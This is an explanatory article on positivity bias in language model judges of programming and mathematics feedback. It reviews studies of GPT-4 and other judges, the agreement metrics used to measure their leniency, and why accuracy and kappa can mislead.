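# Positivity bias in language model judges of educational feedback

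## What does it mean for a language model to score feedback too generously?

Positivity bias is a language model's tendency to score feedback on student work higher than human raters score the same feedback. The model acts as a judge, meaning that a researcher or developer has prompted a language model, such as GPT-4, to score a text against stated criteria. Here the text is the comments a student receives, which very often come from another language model. Much of the research comes from introductory programming courses, where an expert can usually identify what is wrong with a student's program and then check whether a comment on it is right.

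*Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case from a Finnish online course in the programming language Dart. A student had to print the values of a list in reverse order, and wrote a loop that started at position `list.length` and counted down to zero. Dart numbers positions from zero, so the last of five values is at position four, and the loop started one place past the end. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly identified this error, but it also told the student to remove an extra closing brace that wasn't in the program.

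Three yes-or-no questions capture what is good and bad about this comment: whether it names at least one actual error, whether it names all the actual errors, and whether it avoids naming errors that do not exist. The human expert's answers are yes, yes and no. Hellas and colleagues did not give the comment to a language model judge, but suppose a judge had answered yes to all three. It would have agreed with the expert on two questions out of three, yet missed the comment's only fault. That fault could make a beginner spend a long time looking for the brace. In the same study, 48% of 150 comments by GPT-3.5 named at least one problem that was not there, and nearly all the comments sounded confident, including those that were completely wrong.

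### Why developers use judges

It takes experts a long time to read feedback. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, collected model-written feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students and had human experts classify each comment as valid or invalid. For five of the models, this came to about 5,000 comments and an estimated 200 person-hours, or about 40 hours per model. New models appear every few weeks, and a developer deciding whether to switch would have to repeat that work each time. A language model judge can score the same comments without anyone reading them.

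Language model judges are usually used to compare models or prompts over many comments at once. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024), an early test of GPT-4 as a judge, recommends it for such comparisons but advises against using it to vet a single comment before a student sees it. A later education paper, *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), cites the GPT-4 result as a positivity bias "that requires prompt and aggregation controls", and uses a judge only to complement expert evaluation.

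Scoring feedback is a different task from grading student work, because the judge has to decide whether a comment fits the work it is about. As Jain and colleagues point out, a comment can diagnose a mistake correctly and still propose a fix that does not work, or the reverse. Findings about one task do not carry over to the other, so lenient scores for feedback do not show that language models are lenient graders in general. The findings for the two tasks may even be opposite. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models scored essays lower than humans did and penalised minor errors that humans discounted.

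### Rubrics, and what counts as bias

A holistic rubric asks for one overall score, with all the criteria in view at once. An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each criterion. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, take this distinction from education research and apply it to model judges. The three questions about the Dart comment make up a small analytic rubric. (Strictly, education researchers would call a list of yes-or-no questions a checklist, since a rubric also describes levels of quality. The literature on judges seldom observes the difference.)

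*Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) uses six yes-or-no criteria. A comment's explanation of the bug has to be accurate, selective and clear, and so does its proposed fix. Annotators compared the explanations in each comment with a correct description of the program's bug. A comment failed on selectivity if any explanation had no match in that description, unless the comment itself noted that the point was irrelevant. A wrong comment could still pass on clarity if a novice would understand it. By these criteria, the Dart comment's explanation is accurate but not selective.

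Other rubrics use graded scores. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, score feedback from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria: whether it acknowledges what the student got right, identifies a flaw, gives guidance, avoids giving away the answer, and addresses the student conversationally. In their experience, comments that totaled eight or more out of ten were generally acceptable, but a zero on any criterion made a comment unacceptable. A comment with four twos and a zero still totals eight, so a high total or holistic score can hide a disqualifying fault, and a judge that overlooks that fault will seem only slightly too generous.

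Positivity bias is defined against human raters, who do not always agree with each other. The two annotators of the six-criterion study reached only moderate agreement when they independently rated a first batch of 88 comments, and they resolved their differences before continuing. Chen and colleagues had three people rate every comment and took the median. One disagreement between a judge and one expert therefore proves little. The evidence for bias is that the disagreements mostly go in the same direction over many comments. Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias", and others call it leniency or positive bias. Severity is the opposite, a tendency to score lower than human raters do. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text written by itself or by similar models, can add to positivity bias but is distinct from it, because a judge may be too generous no matter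 who wrote the feedback.

### Counting the verdicts

For a yes-or-no criterion, every comment falls into one of four cells. "Positive" means that the feedback meets the criterion.

| | Human: meets the criterion | Human: fails the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: meets the criterion** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Judge: fails the criterion** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

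The invented verdict on the Dart comment is a false positive on the third question. Hellas and colleagues also use "false positive" for nonexistent errors that GPT-3.5 reported in a student's program, but in the table it means a mistake by the judge about the comment.

With N for the total number of comments, the basic measures are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N. This is the share of comments on which judge and human give the same verdict, also known as percent agreement.
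- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of the comments that the judge accepts, this is the share that humans accept too.
- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN). Of the comments that humans accept, this is the share that the judge also accepts. Other names are recall and sensitivity.
- True negative rate = TN / (TN + FP). Of the comments that humans reject, this is the share that the judge also rejects. Another name is specificity.
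- Mean score difference = the average of the judge's score minus the human score. A value above zero indicates positivity bias, and a value below zero indicates severity.

Some studies combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A variant, F0.5, gives precision more weight. Jain and colleagues also use "precision" to mean the share of a feedback-writing model's comments that experts accept as valid.

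The mean score difference works for graded scores and for yes-or-no verdicts. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, it equals (FP − FN) / N, where FP is the number of wrong acceptances, FN the number of wrong rejections, and N the number of comments judged. Because the two kinds of error can cancel, a judge could have a mean difference of zero and still be wrong about a third of the comments.

### Why accuracy misleads

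Suppose humans accept 925 of 1,000 comments and reject 75. This proportion is realistic because about 7.5% of the comments that Jain and colleagues' experts labelled were invalid. A judge that accepts every comment without reading it is then 92.5% accurate. Its precision is also 92.5%, its true positive rate is 100%, and its true negative rate is zero.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty agreement. The formula is

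κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement, the same number as accuracy, and Pe is the agreement that chance alone would produce if the two raters gave their verdicts independently. To get Pe, multiply the judge's share of yes verdicts by the human share, do the same for the no verdicts, and add the two products. For the judge that always answers yes, Pe is 1 × 0.925 + 0 × 0.075 = 0.925. Po is 0.925 as well, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

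Graded scores call for a weighted version, because a judge that gives 2 where a human gives 0 has made a bigger mistake than one that gives 1. Quadratic weighting multiplies each disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × chance share), with w = (judge's score − human score)²

The sums run over all pairs of scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. With only two categories, the weights don't change kappa. Squaring the differences also removes their sign, so weighted kappa doesn't show whether a judge is generous or harsh. A study of positivity bias therefore also needs to report the mean score difference.

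Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) explain in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that when one category is rare, chance agreement rises and kappa drops, even if the raters agree on nearly everything. They advise against comparing kappa values from different studies except in broad terms. The ratings by Chen and colleagues show this effect. On conversational tone, every pair of raters, human or model, gave identical scores to more than 91% of the comments, but the weighted kappas were only 0.24 to 0.46 because almost every comment received a 2. On concealing the answer, the human raters gave identical scores to only 77% to 80% of the comments, but their kappas were much higher, from 0.67 to 0.75.

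Statisticians have proposed alternatives that avoid this drop. One is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but computes chance agreement differently, so its value stays closer to plain agreement when one category is rare. AC1 is hardly an improvement for detecting an over-generous judge, because the judge that always answers yes would have an AC1 of about 0.92, compared with a kappa of zero.

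The table below uses invented counts to compare two judges on several measures. The lenient judge has rates close to those that Jain and colleagues found for most of their 14 models (a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%). The stricter judge resembles Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best of the 14 at rejecting bad feedback. The last row, Youden's J, is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1.

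| 925 good and 75 bad comments | Always yes | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good comments accepted (TP) | 925 | 888 | 777 |
| Bad comments accepted (FP) | 75 | 57 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| Precision | 92.5% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 96% | 84% |
| True negative rate | 0% | 24% | 53% |
| Mean score difference | +7.5 points | +2.0 points | −11.3 points |
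| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The judge that reads nothing scores highest on both accuracy and F1, in the case of F1 because its formula leaves out true negatives. Precision barely varies, since even a judge that accepts every bad comment scores 92.5%. Kappa distinguishes the useless judge from the other two but hardly separates those two from each other, although one catches more than twice as many bad comments.

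The stricter judge also shows that "too generous" can mean either scoring feedback too high on average or accepting too many bad comments. This judge wrongly rejects 148 good comments, which lowers its mean score, so someone who wants to know the overall quality of a feedback system would call it harsh. But it still accepts 35 of the 75 bad comments, so someone who wants to keep bad comments away from students would find it far too lenient. A study that reports only the mean score difference or only the true negative rate doesn't show whether a judge is too generous in the other sense.

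The mean difference also depends heavily on the mix of good and bad comments in the sample. If the lenient judge scored 500 good and 500 bad comments with its two rates unchanged, it would accept 480 of the good ones and 380 of the bad ones. That is 86% in all, where humans accept 50%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 36, and accuracy would fall from 90.6% to 60%. So if nearly all the feedback in a study was good, a small average bias is weak evidence that the judge is safe to use on poor feedback.

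Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what follows for comparisons between models. If x is the true share of good feedback, the share that the judge reports is

y = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. When x changes by some amount, y changes by that amount times (TPR + TNR − 1), which is Youden's J. The lenient judge has a J of 0.20, so it shrinks every real difference to a fifth. Take two feedback systems, one with 90% good comments and one with 70%. The judge would report 94% and 90%, and a developer might reasonably conclude that the cheaper one will do.

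For this reason Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which carries the same information as J on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this advice in 100,000 simulated scenarios with three judges each. In 75.2% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' rates at random between 0 and 1, whereas real judges of feedback seem to cluster at high true positive rates, so the size of the advantage may be different for them. The algebraic argument for balanced accuracy still holds, provided that a judge's two rates stay about the same from one feedback system to the next.

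They also reject kappa for this purpose, arguing that it measures consistency between two raters rather than accuracy against a known truth. That argument is less convincing for feedback than for tasks with firm answers, because two programming experts can disagree about whether an explanation is clear, and then the human label is one rater's opinion. Kappa is still a fair way to compare how well a judge agrees with humans to how well humans agree with each other on the same comments, but it is a poor guide to how many bad comments the judge will approve.

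### When the ranking is right and the scores are wrong

Correlations don't measure how high the scores are. Suppose humans give three comments 1, 2 and 3 points out of 5, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. Every score is two points too high, but the order is the same. The Pearson correlation is 1, the highest possible value. So are Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the positions of items in two rankings, and Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the two raters order the same way minus the share they order differently.

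Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's tau because models and humans tend to use the same scale differently, and they wanted a measure that such shifts would not affect. The choice is sensible for comparing versions of a rubric, but it means that their agreement figures cannot show even a large positivity bias.

The problem also appears in real data. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judge models mark nine other models' answers to trivia questions, which human markers had marked with almost perfect agreement. Some judges agreed with the humans on more than 90% of the answers and still gave models overall scores that were more than 10 points off. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached only 0.66 on Scott's pi, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A text search that marked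 an answer correct if it contained the reference answer reached 0.99. Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order, which a very lenient teacher could also do.

A judge that ranks feedback correctly but scores it too high can be good enough for some decisions. A developer choosing between two prompts only needs to know which is better. But a school that wants to know whether nine in ten comments are free of invented errors needs the scores themselves to be accurate, and a rank correlation of 0.99 gives no information about that.

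## What did the first test of GPT-4 as a judge of programming feedback find?

In May 2024, Koutcheme and colleagues published a paper comparing GPT-4's verdicts on programming feedback with a human expert's, and concluded that GPT-4 had "a bias toward positively rating feedback". The paper appeared at ITiCSE, a peer-reviewed conference on computing education. In the first of its two experiments, GPT-4 and the expert judged the same comments. In the second, the researchers had GPT-4 alone rate feedback from several models, including open ones such as Zephyr and Code Llama, to find out whether a school could use open models in place of OpenAI's.

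### The comments and the prompt

The comments in the first experiment came from the Finnish Dart course. Hellas and colleagues had taken the fifteen exercises that drew the most requests for help in 2022, sampled ten requests from each, and used GPT-3.5 to write a comment on each of the 150 programs. Students could ask for help only after their program had failed the automatic tests. Every program in the sample had at least one error, and the average was 1.9. The course's teacher, who had taught beginners for more than ten years, listed the errors in each program.

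Koutcheme and colleagues used the same three yes-or-no questions that the Dart comment illustrated. The questions were whether the feedback mentioned all the actual errors (completeness), whether it mentioned at least one (perceptivity), and whether it avoided inventing any (selectivity).

For each comment, GPT-4 had to give all three verdicts in response to a single prompt, without adding any commentary. It therefore could not work through the student's program in writing before answering.

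### The results

Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the expert was 0.48 for completeness, 0.22 for perceptivity and 0.40 for selectivity. Koutcheme and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, but by the usual convention only the value for completeness is moderate and the other two are fair.

Kappa does not show which way the disagreements went, but the four cells for each criterion can be worked out from the accuracy, precision and recall that Koutcheme and colleagues report. On the completeness criterion, the expert accepted 82 comments and rejected 68. A recall of 0.95 means that GPT-4 accepted 78 of the 82, since 77 would give 0.94 and 79 would give 0.96. A precision of about 0.70 means that those 78 were about 70% of all the comments GPT-4 accepted, so it accepted 111 or 112. Only 111 gives a kappa of 0.48. The table below shows the cells reconstructed this way for all three criteria,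 since the paper does not print them.

| 150 comments by GPT-3.5 | Completeness | Perceptivity | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepted | 82 | 123 | 78 |
| GPT-4 accepted | 111 | 146 | 112 |
| Correct acceptances (TP) | 78 | 123 | 73 |
| False acceptances (FP) | 33 | 23 | 39 |
| False rejections (FN) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct rejections (TN) | 35 | 4 | 33 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 85% | 71% |
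| True positive rate | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| True negative rate | 51% | 15% | 46% |
| Mean score difference | +19 points | +15 points | +23 points |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

GPT-4's verdict differed from the expert's in 104 of 450 cases, and in 95 of those its verdict was more favorable. GPT-4 approved about half of the incomplete comments and slightly more than half of the comments with an invented error.

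GPT-4 had its highest accuracy and lowest kappa on perceptivity, one of the three criteria. The expert found that 82% of the comments met this criterion by identifying at least one real error in the student's program, so a judge that always answered yes would have been 82% accurate. GPT-4 reached 85% by correctly rejecting four comments, but it accepted the other 23 that failed.

The printed counts are not fully consistent. Koutcheme and colleagues list 113, 127 and 106 as GPT-4's "predicted" totals for the three criteria, which appear to be the numbers of comments it accepted. They also give 127 as the expert's total for perceptivity. If GPT-4 and the expert accepted equally many comments, GPT-4's false acceptances would equal its false rejections, so its precision would equal its recall. But the reported precision is about 0.84 and the reported recall is 1. The expert's totals for the three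 criteria, 82, 127 and 78, add up to 287, but the printed sum is 283. Hellas and colleagues originally counted 123 perceptive comments, which would make the sum correct.

GPT-4's totals are most likely the numbers of correct verdicts, since out of 150 they match the accuracies of 75%, 85% and 71% exactly. If 113 is instead the number of comments that GPT-4 called complete, the table changes slightly, to 79 correct acceptances, 34 false acceptances, 3 false rejections and 34 correct rejections. Its recall differs from the reported figure by a hundredth. The main finding is the same, since GPT-4 would then have passed exactly half of the 68 incomplete comments.

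### GPT-4's yes and GPT-4's no

If the teacher had shown students only the 111 comments that GPT-4 judged complete, the feedback would have been somewhat better but still often wrong. The share of incomplete comments would have fallen from 45% to 30%, the share with invented errors from 48% to 35%, and the share that found no real errors from 18% to 16%.

GPT-4's rejections were much more reliable than its approvals. The expert agreed with 35 of its 39 rejections for incompleteness (90%), 33 of 38 on selectivity, and all four on perceptivity. A developer could therefore reasonably have generated a new comment or called a teacher when GPT-4 rejected one, but its approval added little reason to trust a comment.

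These numbers support Koutcheme and colleagues' advice against letting such a judge approve individual comments for students. Their claim that GPT-4 can compare feedback systems needs separate evidence. Their first experiment could not provide it, because all 150 comments came from one system, GPT-3.5.

### Why a judge of single comments may still compare systems

Collot and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with the same error rates for two systems shrinks the difference between their scores but does not reverse it. With GPT-4's error rates for completeness, a system would score about 76% if 60% of its comments were complete, and about 67% if 40% were.

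Because the gap is smaller, the developer needs a larger sample. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 95 comments per system with human ratings and about 360 with GPT-4's. GPT-4 can rate 360 comments in minutes, so using it is usually worthwhile despite the larger sample.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove a general version of this argument. If scores have only two levels, and a judge does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for every system, then its scores are enough to recover the true ranking, given enough data, even if the error rates are unknown. With three or more levels the guarantee fails, because different patterns of error can explain the same scores and imply different rankings. The guarantee can therefore apply to yes-or-no criteria like those of Koutcheme and colleagues.

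However, the condition that error rates be equal is hard to meet. In the example above, GPT-4 passed 49% of each system's incomplete comments. If the weaker system wrote more fluently, GPT-4 might pass more of its incomplete comments, and above 64% the weaker system would score higher. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about tests of judges in general. Counting a judge's errors is not enough, because its ranking depends on how those errors are distributed across systems.

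Equal rates are also doubtful because "incomplete" covers both comments that name some of the errors and comments that name none. A judge may well catch one kind more easily than the other, and two systems will rarely produce them in the same proportions. The judge's overall rate for incomplete comments would then differ between the systems, even if it favored neither.

Gera and colleagues tested how well 48 judges rank systems. Some judges were language models with different prompts, and others were reward models (models trained to output a quality score). The judges rated the responses of 63 systems to 500 instructions. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous responses. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human ranking. Judges that did better on a benchmark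 of single decisions did not always rank systems better.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) registered a prediction that judges with low agreement on single items would still rank systems well, with a median tau above 0.8. Five judges compared pairs of responses from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. Agreement with the users' votes was low, as they expected, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. Tau was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which is close to no relation.

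In that study the judges with the highest kappas also produced the best rankings, so agreement on single items had some bearing on ranking. But the study covered only nine systems, and the votes reflect what users liked about chat responses, which may have little to do with whether an explanation of a bug is correct. Still, the ability to rank systems depends on the judge and the task, so a developer can't assume GPT-4 has it for programming feedback just because other judges have shown it elsewhere.

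### GPT-4's verdict on its own feedback

The second experiment by Koutcheme and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. GPT-4 also wrote feedback in that experiment, and when it judged its own comments, it rated 99% of them as meeting all three criteria.

This figure is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 5% of GPT-3.5's complete comments and 6% of its selective ones. At those rates, it would have accepted no more than about 94% of its own feedback on all three criteria, even if every comment had been flawless. Chance does not explain the gap well, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two true positive rates reach only about 98% and 97%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have applied the criteria differently to its own comments than to GPT-3.5's.

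GPT-4's good comments may have been clearer and easier to recognise as good, or GPT-4 may have favoured its own output. Either way, the error rates differed between the two feedback writers, so the guarantee for rankings no longer applies. Vossler and colleagues prove a weaker result for judges that treat their own output differently, but it requires at least two judges and four systems. Because GPT-4 was the only judge, its scores could not be used to determine its own place in the ranking.

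Human ratings from other studies suggest that the 99% was far too high. Azaiz, Kiesler and Strickroth (2024), in *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4*, used GPT-4 Turbo to comment on 55 student programs from a Java course in Munich, three times each. They judged 52% of the 165 comments to be fully correct and complete. One comment described starting a counter at 0 as a logical error but then added that the program's output would be the same.

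Their study is an inexact check. The prompt asked for "all kinds of errors" and suggestions about style, and did not include a model solution. More than half of the programs for the easier of the two exercises were already correct, so the model had more chances to criticise code that was fine. These differences could explain part of the gap between 52% and 99%, but hardly all of it.

In *Generative AI for Programming Education*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) had two experts rate GPT-4's hints for 25 faulty Python programs, and 66% of the hints met every requirement. One requirement, that a hint should not reveal too much of the solution, was absent from Koutcheme and colleagues' experiment, so some of the hints that failed would have passed there. In Koutcheme and colleagues' later Python study, most judges again answered yes most of the time, while human annotators found that 39%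 of the comments by the newer GPT-4o met all the criteria.

GPT-4 was probably right, however, to rate its own feedback above GPT-3.5's. In Phung and colleagues' study, experts approved only 18% of the hints from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Azaiz and colleagues report that 31% of GPT-3.5's comments in an earlier study of the same course were complete and fully correct, compared with 52% for GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the view that a judge can give badly wrong scores and still rank systems correctly. But the comparison was easy, because GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4. A score of 99% also leaves almost no room for a higher one, so the same judge could not have shown that a better prompt or a newer model had improved on GPT-4's feedback.

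### How much weight the study can bear

The test compared GPT-4's judgments with those of one expert. If that expert was unusually strict, GPT-4 would look generous even if it wasn't. This matters most for selectivity, because the teacher listed only the errors that a teacher would give feedback on. A comment that raised a real but minor point outside the list may have counted as inventing an error, even though accepting it would have been reasonable.

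The expert's strictness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The expert would need to have wrongly rejected 29 of the 68 comments to cancel the imbalance on completeness. Perceptivity leaves even less room for interpretation, since a comment had to name only one real error to pass. But without a second expert, there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed about these comments, or whether GPT-4's kappa of 0.48 was much lower than a second expert's would have been.

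The effective sample is also smaller than 150 comments. GPT-4's true negative rate for perceptivity is based on 27 comments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 32%. The interval for completeness is 40% to 63%. These intervals treat the comments as independent, although ten came from each exercise. GPT-3.5 invented an error in nine of the ten comments on each of two exercises, one on the difference between two numbers and one on whether a number is positive, negative or zero. Those two exercises supplied about a quarter of the comments that failed on selectivity. If GPT-4 judged either exercise poorly, its overall true negative rate for selectivity would drop noticeably.

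All the feedback came from one model in one course, and nearly half of it failed on completeness or selectivity. This mix of good and bad feedback made the bias in the average scores very visible. If GPT-4's error rates for completeness stayed the same, it would overstate the share of complete comments for any system whose true share is below about 91%, and slightly understate it for any system above that.

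## Does the bias appear with other models, subjects and rubrics?

Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested as judges of programming feedback approved at least three quarters of the bad comments, so the bias extends well beyond GPT-4. The evidence from mathematics and tutoring conversations is less clear, mainly because researchers there usually report how closely a judge agrees with humans without saying which was more generous.

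### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

The 366 faulty programs came from 69 high-school Python assignments. Each of the 14 models, which included several versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, wrote a corrected program and a list of comments tied to line numbers. All 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models.

| Writer | Comments | Wrong advice | Refers to code that isn't there | Share valid |
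|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 911 | 83 | 40 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 873 | 32 | 8 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,230 | 82 | 6 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,019 | 54 | 12 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 894 | 61 | 3 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1,046 | 50 | 22 | 93.1% |
| All six | 5,973 | 362 | 91 | 92.4% |

The experts applied the label "valid" fairly broadly, including to 755 suggestions about code quality and 145 comments that gave only inessential information. They also labelled each comment separately, whereas in the Finnish Dart study a single invented error made the whole feedback fail on selectivity. The six writers produced 2,196 lists of comments, so at most 21% of the lists contained any of the 453 invalid comments. These differences help explain why so little of this feedback was bad, when nearly half of GPT-3.5's feedback failed in the Finnish study.

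The judges had more help than GPT-4 did in the first test. Their prompt included instructions to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the writer's corrected program, and write a short analysis of each comment before judging it valid or invalid. They also had the automatic test results and a worked example. They were still far too lenient, so the bare yes-or-no format can't be the only reason for GPT-4's leniency in the first test.

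If a judge accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones, only a third of its rejections would be right. GPT-4's rejections were far more reliable in the Finnish study because a much larger share of the comments in that study were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. At those rates, a teacher who reread everything it rejected would find nearly four valid comments for every invalid one.

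A model's rank on Chatbot Arena was a poor guide to its skill as a judge, and some high-ranked models were bad at rejecting invalid feedback. The judges also made many of the same mistakes. 26% of the invalid comments were accepted as valid by every judge (the figure is 29% in one of the paper's captions). About 58% of the valid comments got the right verdict from all 14 judges, compared with only 2% of the invalid ones.

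The bias is much harder to see in the judges' average scores. For Qwen Coder Plus, whose comments were 92.8% valid, the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error was an underestimate of 17.6 points. No judge could have overestimated this model by more than 7.2 points, because only 7.2% of its comments were bad. Strictness may not explain all of the underestimate. About 9.7% of all verdicts were unusable, often because the judge had not reproduced the comment or line number correctly, and Jain and colleagues' formula for a judge's estimate counts a comment without a usable verdict as not accepted.

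### Mathematics feedback

In March 2024, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues had already used GPT-4 to judge mathematics feedback in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, because they needed a cheap way to score training data. Their questions came from Eedi, an online platform for middle-school mathematics, and each feedback message responded to one wrong answer. Teachers wrote some of the messages, and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and Codex, wrote the others.

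GPT-4 received the question, the correct answer, a worked solution, the student's answer and the feedback. It answered five yes-or-no questions in one response, with a short explanation before each answer. To check its answers, the researchers and a graduate student with teaching experience rated 80 messages without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 76% across the criteria. Its overall scores, which were zero for any message with an incorrect statement, correlated at 0.56 with the human scores.

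Scarlatos and colleagues report precision and recall for each criterion. Recall divided by precision equals the number of messages the judge accepted divided by the number humans accepted, so a ratio above 1 means the judge accepted more messages than the humans did. The fifth column of the table below gives this ratio. The sixth gives approximate kappas reconstructed from the same figures, treating the average of the two annotators as one rater. Rounding makes the kappa for the second criterion too uncertain to include.

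| Criterion | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | GPT-4's acceptances per 100 human ones | Kappa, GPT-4 and human | Kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no incorrect statement | 77% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 103 | about 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 91% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 103 | – | 0.46 |
| Suggests how to improve | 73% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 96 | about 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Points out the student's error | 68% | 0.56 | 0.85 | 152 | about 0.4 | 0.53 |
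| Has a positive tone | 72% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 36 | about 0.3 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 was clearly too generous on only one criterion, whether the feedback correctly pointed out the student's error. By the same reconstruction, it accepted about 59% of the messages on that criterion, while the humans accepted about 39%. This 20-point gap is similar to the 15- to 23-point gaps in the Finnish programming study. GPT-4 accepted about 21 of the roughly 49 messages that the humans rejected.

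GPT-4 was harsher than the humans on tone, by about 22 points. A simple average of the five criteria would therefore have shown almost no bias, even though GPT-4 was far off on two of them. The evidence for its harshness is weaker than the evidence for its generosity, because the two humans hardly agreed about tone, and Scarlatos and colleagues thought GPT-4's judgments of tone were more reasonable than they look from the figures.

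One of GPT-4's wrong approvals was of feedback on a question about a jacket with 20% off and a further 10% off for customers with a loyalty card. The total reduction is 28%, but the student answered 8%. The feedback said the student had added the two discounts, which would have given 30%, not 8%. GPT-4 found nothing incorrect in the feedback and credited it with identifying the mistake.

When GPT-4 judged whether messages contained an incorrect statement, it accepted almost exactly as many as the humans did. It approved about 30% of the messages that the humans rejected, but it also rejected a similar number that the humans accepted. Its true negative rate of about 70% is still much better than that of most judges of Python feedback.

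Several things besides the subject could explain this. Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked solution, but gave the models that wrote the feedback only the final answer so that they would make more mistakes. The worked solution may have made those mistakes easy to spot. The prompt was also unusual in asking whether the feedback made any incorrect statements, so "no" was the favorable answer. While developing the prompt, the researchers had found that this wording worked better than asking whether the feedback was correct. With only 80 messages and one judge, the study can't separate these explanations.

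### Tutoring conversations

In a tutoring conversation, the feedback is a tutor's next reply to a student who has made a mistake. Judges must also score qualities such as whether the reply leaves the student something to do.

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) tests two language model judges on MRBench, a benchmark the team built from 192 mathematics conversations. It contains 1,596 replies by human tutors and seven language models, with human labels on eight criteria. The annotators agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.71. The judges were Prometheus 2, an open model trained to evaluate text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model. Most of their scores correlated negatively with the human labels, and Maurya and colleagues concluded that both judges were unreliable.

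Some of the correlations were suspiciously strong, such as the −0.80 between Llama's guidance scores and the human labels for replies by novice human tutors. A judge that couldn't recognise good guidance would have a correlation near zero, so it seems more likely that Llama recognised it but reversed the scale. The prompt defined 1 as "yes" and 3 as "no", whereas on most rating scales a higher number is better. A reversed scale can't explain all the results, because scores for how human a reply sounded used the same scale and had weak positive correlations. For the stronger tutors, most correlations were close to zero, partly because their replies hardly varied. For example, humans found that 94% of GPT-4's replies identified the student's mistake. None of these correlations shows whether the judges were generous or harsh.

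A more specific rubric improved agreement with experts in *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 770 problems shows a student's handwritten work at a point where the student is stuck. Annotators wrote down the insight the student needs, the operation to apply and the next step. Using these as reference answers, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a yes-or-no score on each of six criteria. Its total scores correlated with expert scores at 0.725, compared with 0.625 for an ordinary judge prompt. The improvement could come from the narrower criteria or from the reference answers, since the rubric included both. As with MRBench, the correlation doesn't show whether the judge was too generous.

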